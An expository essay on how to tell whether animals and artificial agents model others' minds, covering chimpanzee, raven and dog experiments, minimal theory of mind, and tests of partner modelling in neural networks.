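In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. In experiments, subordinate chimpanzees favoured food hidden from a dominant one, which seemed to show that they have this ability to a limited extent. *Vicarious representation* reports that later experiments with sufficient controls replicated the finding.

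Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, and later Derek Penn and Povinelli, objected that such results do not require an understanding of minds, because a chimpanzee might simply have learned rules about how others behave. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (2024) gives as an example the rule that an agent will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it.

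The objection is hard to answer because a mind reader needs the same evidence as a behaviour reader. It has to notice the other animal's open eyes and the direction of its body, infer that it sees the food, and predict that it will approach. A behaviour reader goes directly from the cues to the prediction. Both should therefore behave the same way in any experiment where the cues are familiar. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the logical problem.

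Andrew Whiten proposed looking for an intervening variable, a single internal state that links many cues to many responses. Suppose four cues indicate that a partner can see some food, and each of them matters for five decisions. An agent with a separate rule for each pairing of cue and decision needs 20 rules, while an agent with one state for "the partner sees the food" needs nine links, four into the state and five out of it. If researchers teach both agents a fifth cue for only one decision, the agent with the common state should apply it to the other four decisions at once, while the agent with separate rules should have to learn each one. In an artificial network, researchers can also look for the common state directly and edit it.

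*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls this the closest thing to a proposal that both sides could accept. It also explains why the false-belief test cannot settle the dispute, which is about seeing, whereas the test concerns beliefs and its clearest versions use language. Even with an intervening variable, sceptics could object that the common state might stand for an unobstructed line between the other animal's eyes and the food, which is a spatial fact rather than a mental one.

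Another approach uses a cue that the animal can interpret only from its own experience. In the dog study, dogs learned for themselves that one new screen was transparent and another opaque. They remembered the difference but did not use it to work out what a person behind the screen could see. Ravens did better in a related test. They had learned to look through a peephole, and when they later heard another raven next door, they guarded their hidden food more carefully if the peephole was open. No competitor was visible, so they could not have been following its gaze.

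Lurz has argued that even this kind of test does not rule out a behaviour reader that knows about lines of sight. He would prefer to test whether an animal expects others to act on how something looks to them when that differs from how it really is.

Researchers could also give the screen test to an artificial agent. If the agent used what it had learned while alone to predict its partner's behaviour, they could ablate the units that respond both when its own view is blocked and when its partner's is. This would test whether the agent relied on a shared code.

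### Tracking beliefs without a full theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that an animal or a child could keep track of what others believe, within limits, without representing beliefs as such. Their account uses a few simpler notions. An agent's field is the set of objects near enough and suitably placed for the agent to perceive or act on. As a first approximation, an agent encounters an object when the object is in its field. The agent then registers the object at the place where it last encountered it, and will act as if the object were still there.

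This is enough to pass many false-belief tests. If food moves while the partner is away, the partner still registers it in the old place and will go there. The position unit could contribute to this account because working out the partner's field requires knowing where the partner is.

Registration links an agent to an object and a place, regardless of how the agent thinks of the object. For example, a box of food might be red on one side and blue on the other. A partner who has seen only the red side watches the box disappear behind a screen on the left. The box turns round behind the screen, comes out with its blue side showing and moves behind a screen on the right. The partner takes it for a second box and will look for the food on the left. An agent that uses only registration should wrongly predict that the partner will look on the right, where the partner last encountered the box.

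The table shows where an agent would expect its partner to look, depending on how the agent makes that prediction. In each test, the food starts on the left and ends up on the right.

| What the agent keeps track of | Food moves while the partner is away | Food moves behind a new opaque screen that the partner is facing | Two-coloured box moves in view of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's position and speed | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
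| Where the food is | Right | Right | Right |
| Where the food was when the partner last faced it | Left | Right | Right |
| Where the partner registers the food | Left | Left | Right |
| What the partner believes | Left | Left | Left |

The agent knows from its own experience that the new screen is opaque. For the fourth row, we assume that it takes this into account when working out its partner's field of view. The first test alone cannot distinguish the last three rows, so an agent could pass a standard false-belief test by using a rule about which way its partner was facing.

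Some evidence suggests that people have the same limit. Jason Low and others reported in 2014 that three-year-olds' eye movements seemed to reflect a character's false beliefs about an object's existence, but not about its identity. Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman found something similar in adults a year later. In *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Low, Apperly and colleagues propose that people have two systems, an efficient one that works with a minimal model of the mind and a flexible one that develops later and represents beliefs in full. Critics reply that infants are already more flexible than the minimal account allows.

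Matching a row of the table would show how an agent predicts its partner, but not that its network contains a separate variable for registration or belief. Researchers could search for a mapping from the network's activity to such a variable, but one is easy to find if any mapping is allowed. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof that, under fairly weak assumptions, a large enough network that solves a task can be mapped onto any algorithm that solves it. They conclude that a mapping explains more if it also predicts what the network will do in new situations. A mapping to a belief variable found in the first test should therefore also predict what the network does in the other two.

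### Words and results

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the results. According to *Vicarious representation*, the only consensus about chimpanzees seems to be that they have a theory of mind on some interpretations of the term and not on others. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who say that chimpanzees have one if the term covers goals and perceptions, but probably don't if it requires understanding false beliefs. Whether to call the ball-sensitive unit social is likewise a choice of words once we know how the network uses it.

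The term "representation" is no clearer. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers in the cognitive sciences and concluded that their use of the term is confused and unclear. According to Brain Inspired, they have since argued that this may be acceptable, perhaps because a loose term helps different disciplines communicate. Baker, Lange and colleagues also decline to choose a single definition, since their three levels suit different research projects. Problems arise when someone establishes a claim in a weak sense and then relies on it in a strong one, for instance by measuring information and concluding that an agent understands its partner.

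Engineers use a broad definition of agent modelling. In a 2018 survey, Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone treat it as predicting properties of another agent, such as its actions, goals or beliefs. By this standard, a behaviour reader with good rules models its partner just as much as a mind reader does. Even a program that assumes its partner will keep going in a straight line has a simple model of the partner's actions, although it would predict a ball's motion in the same way.

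Papoudakis and colleagues also distinguish explicit modelling, in which a separate part of the system learns to describe the partner, from implicit modelling by the memory of an ordinary agent. Their own method is explicit and learns partly by reconstructing the partner's observations. This need not involve taking the partner's perspective. In two of their three games, the partners could see everything, so an accurate guess about what a partner observed was the same as an accurate guess about the state of the game.

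In the remaining game, each agent could see the other's colour but not its own. The self therefore had information that its partner lacked, but this gap was the same in every episode, so the system could learn to always leave out the partner's colour. A stronger test would block the partner's view in only some episodes. A system that tracks what its partner can see should then leave the hidden objects out of its reconstruction, even when the self can see them.
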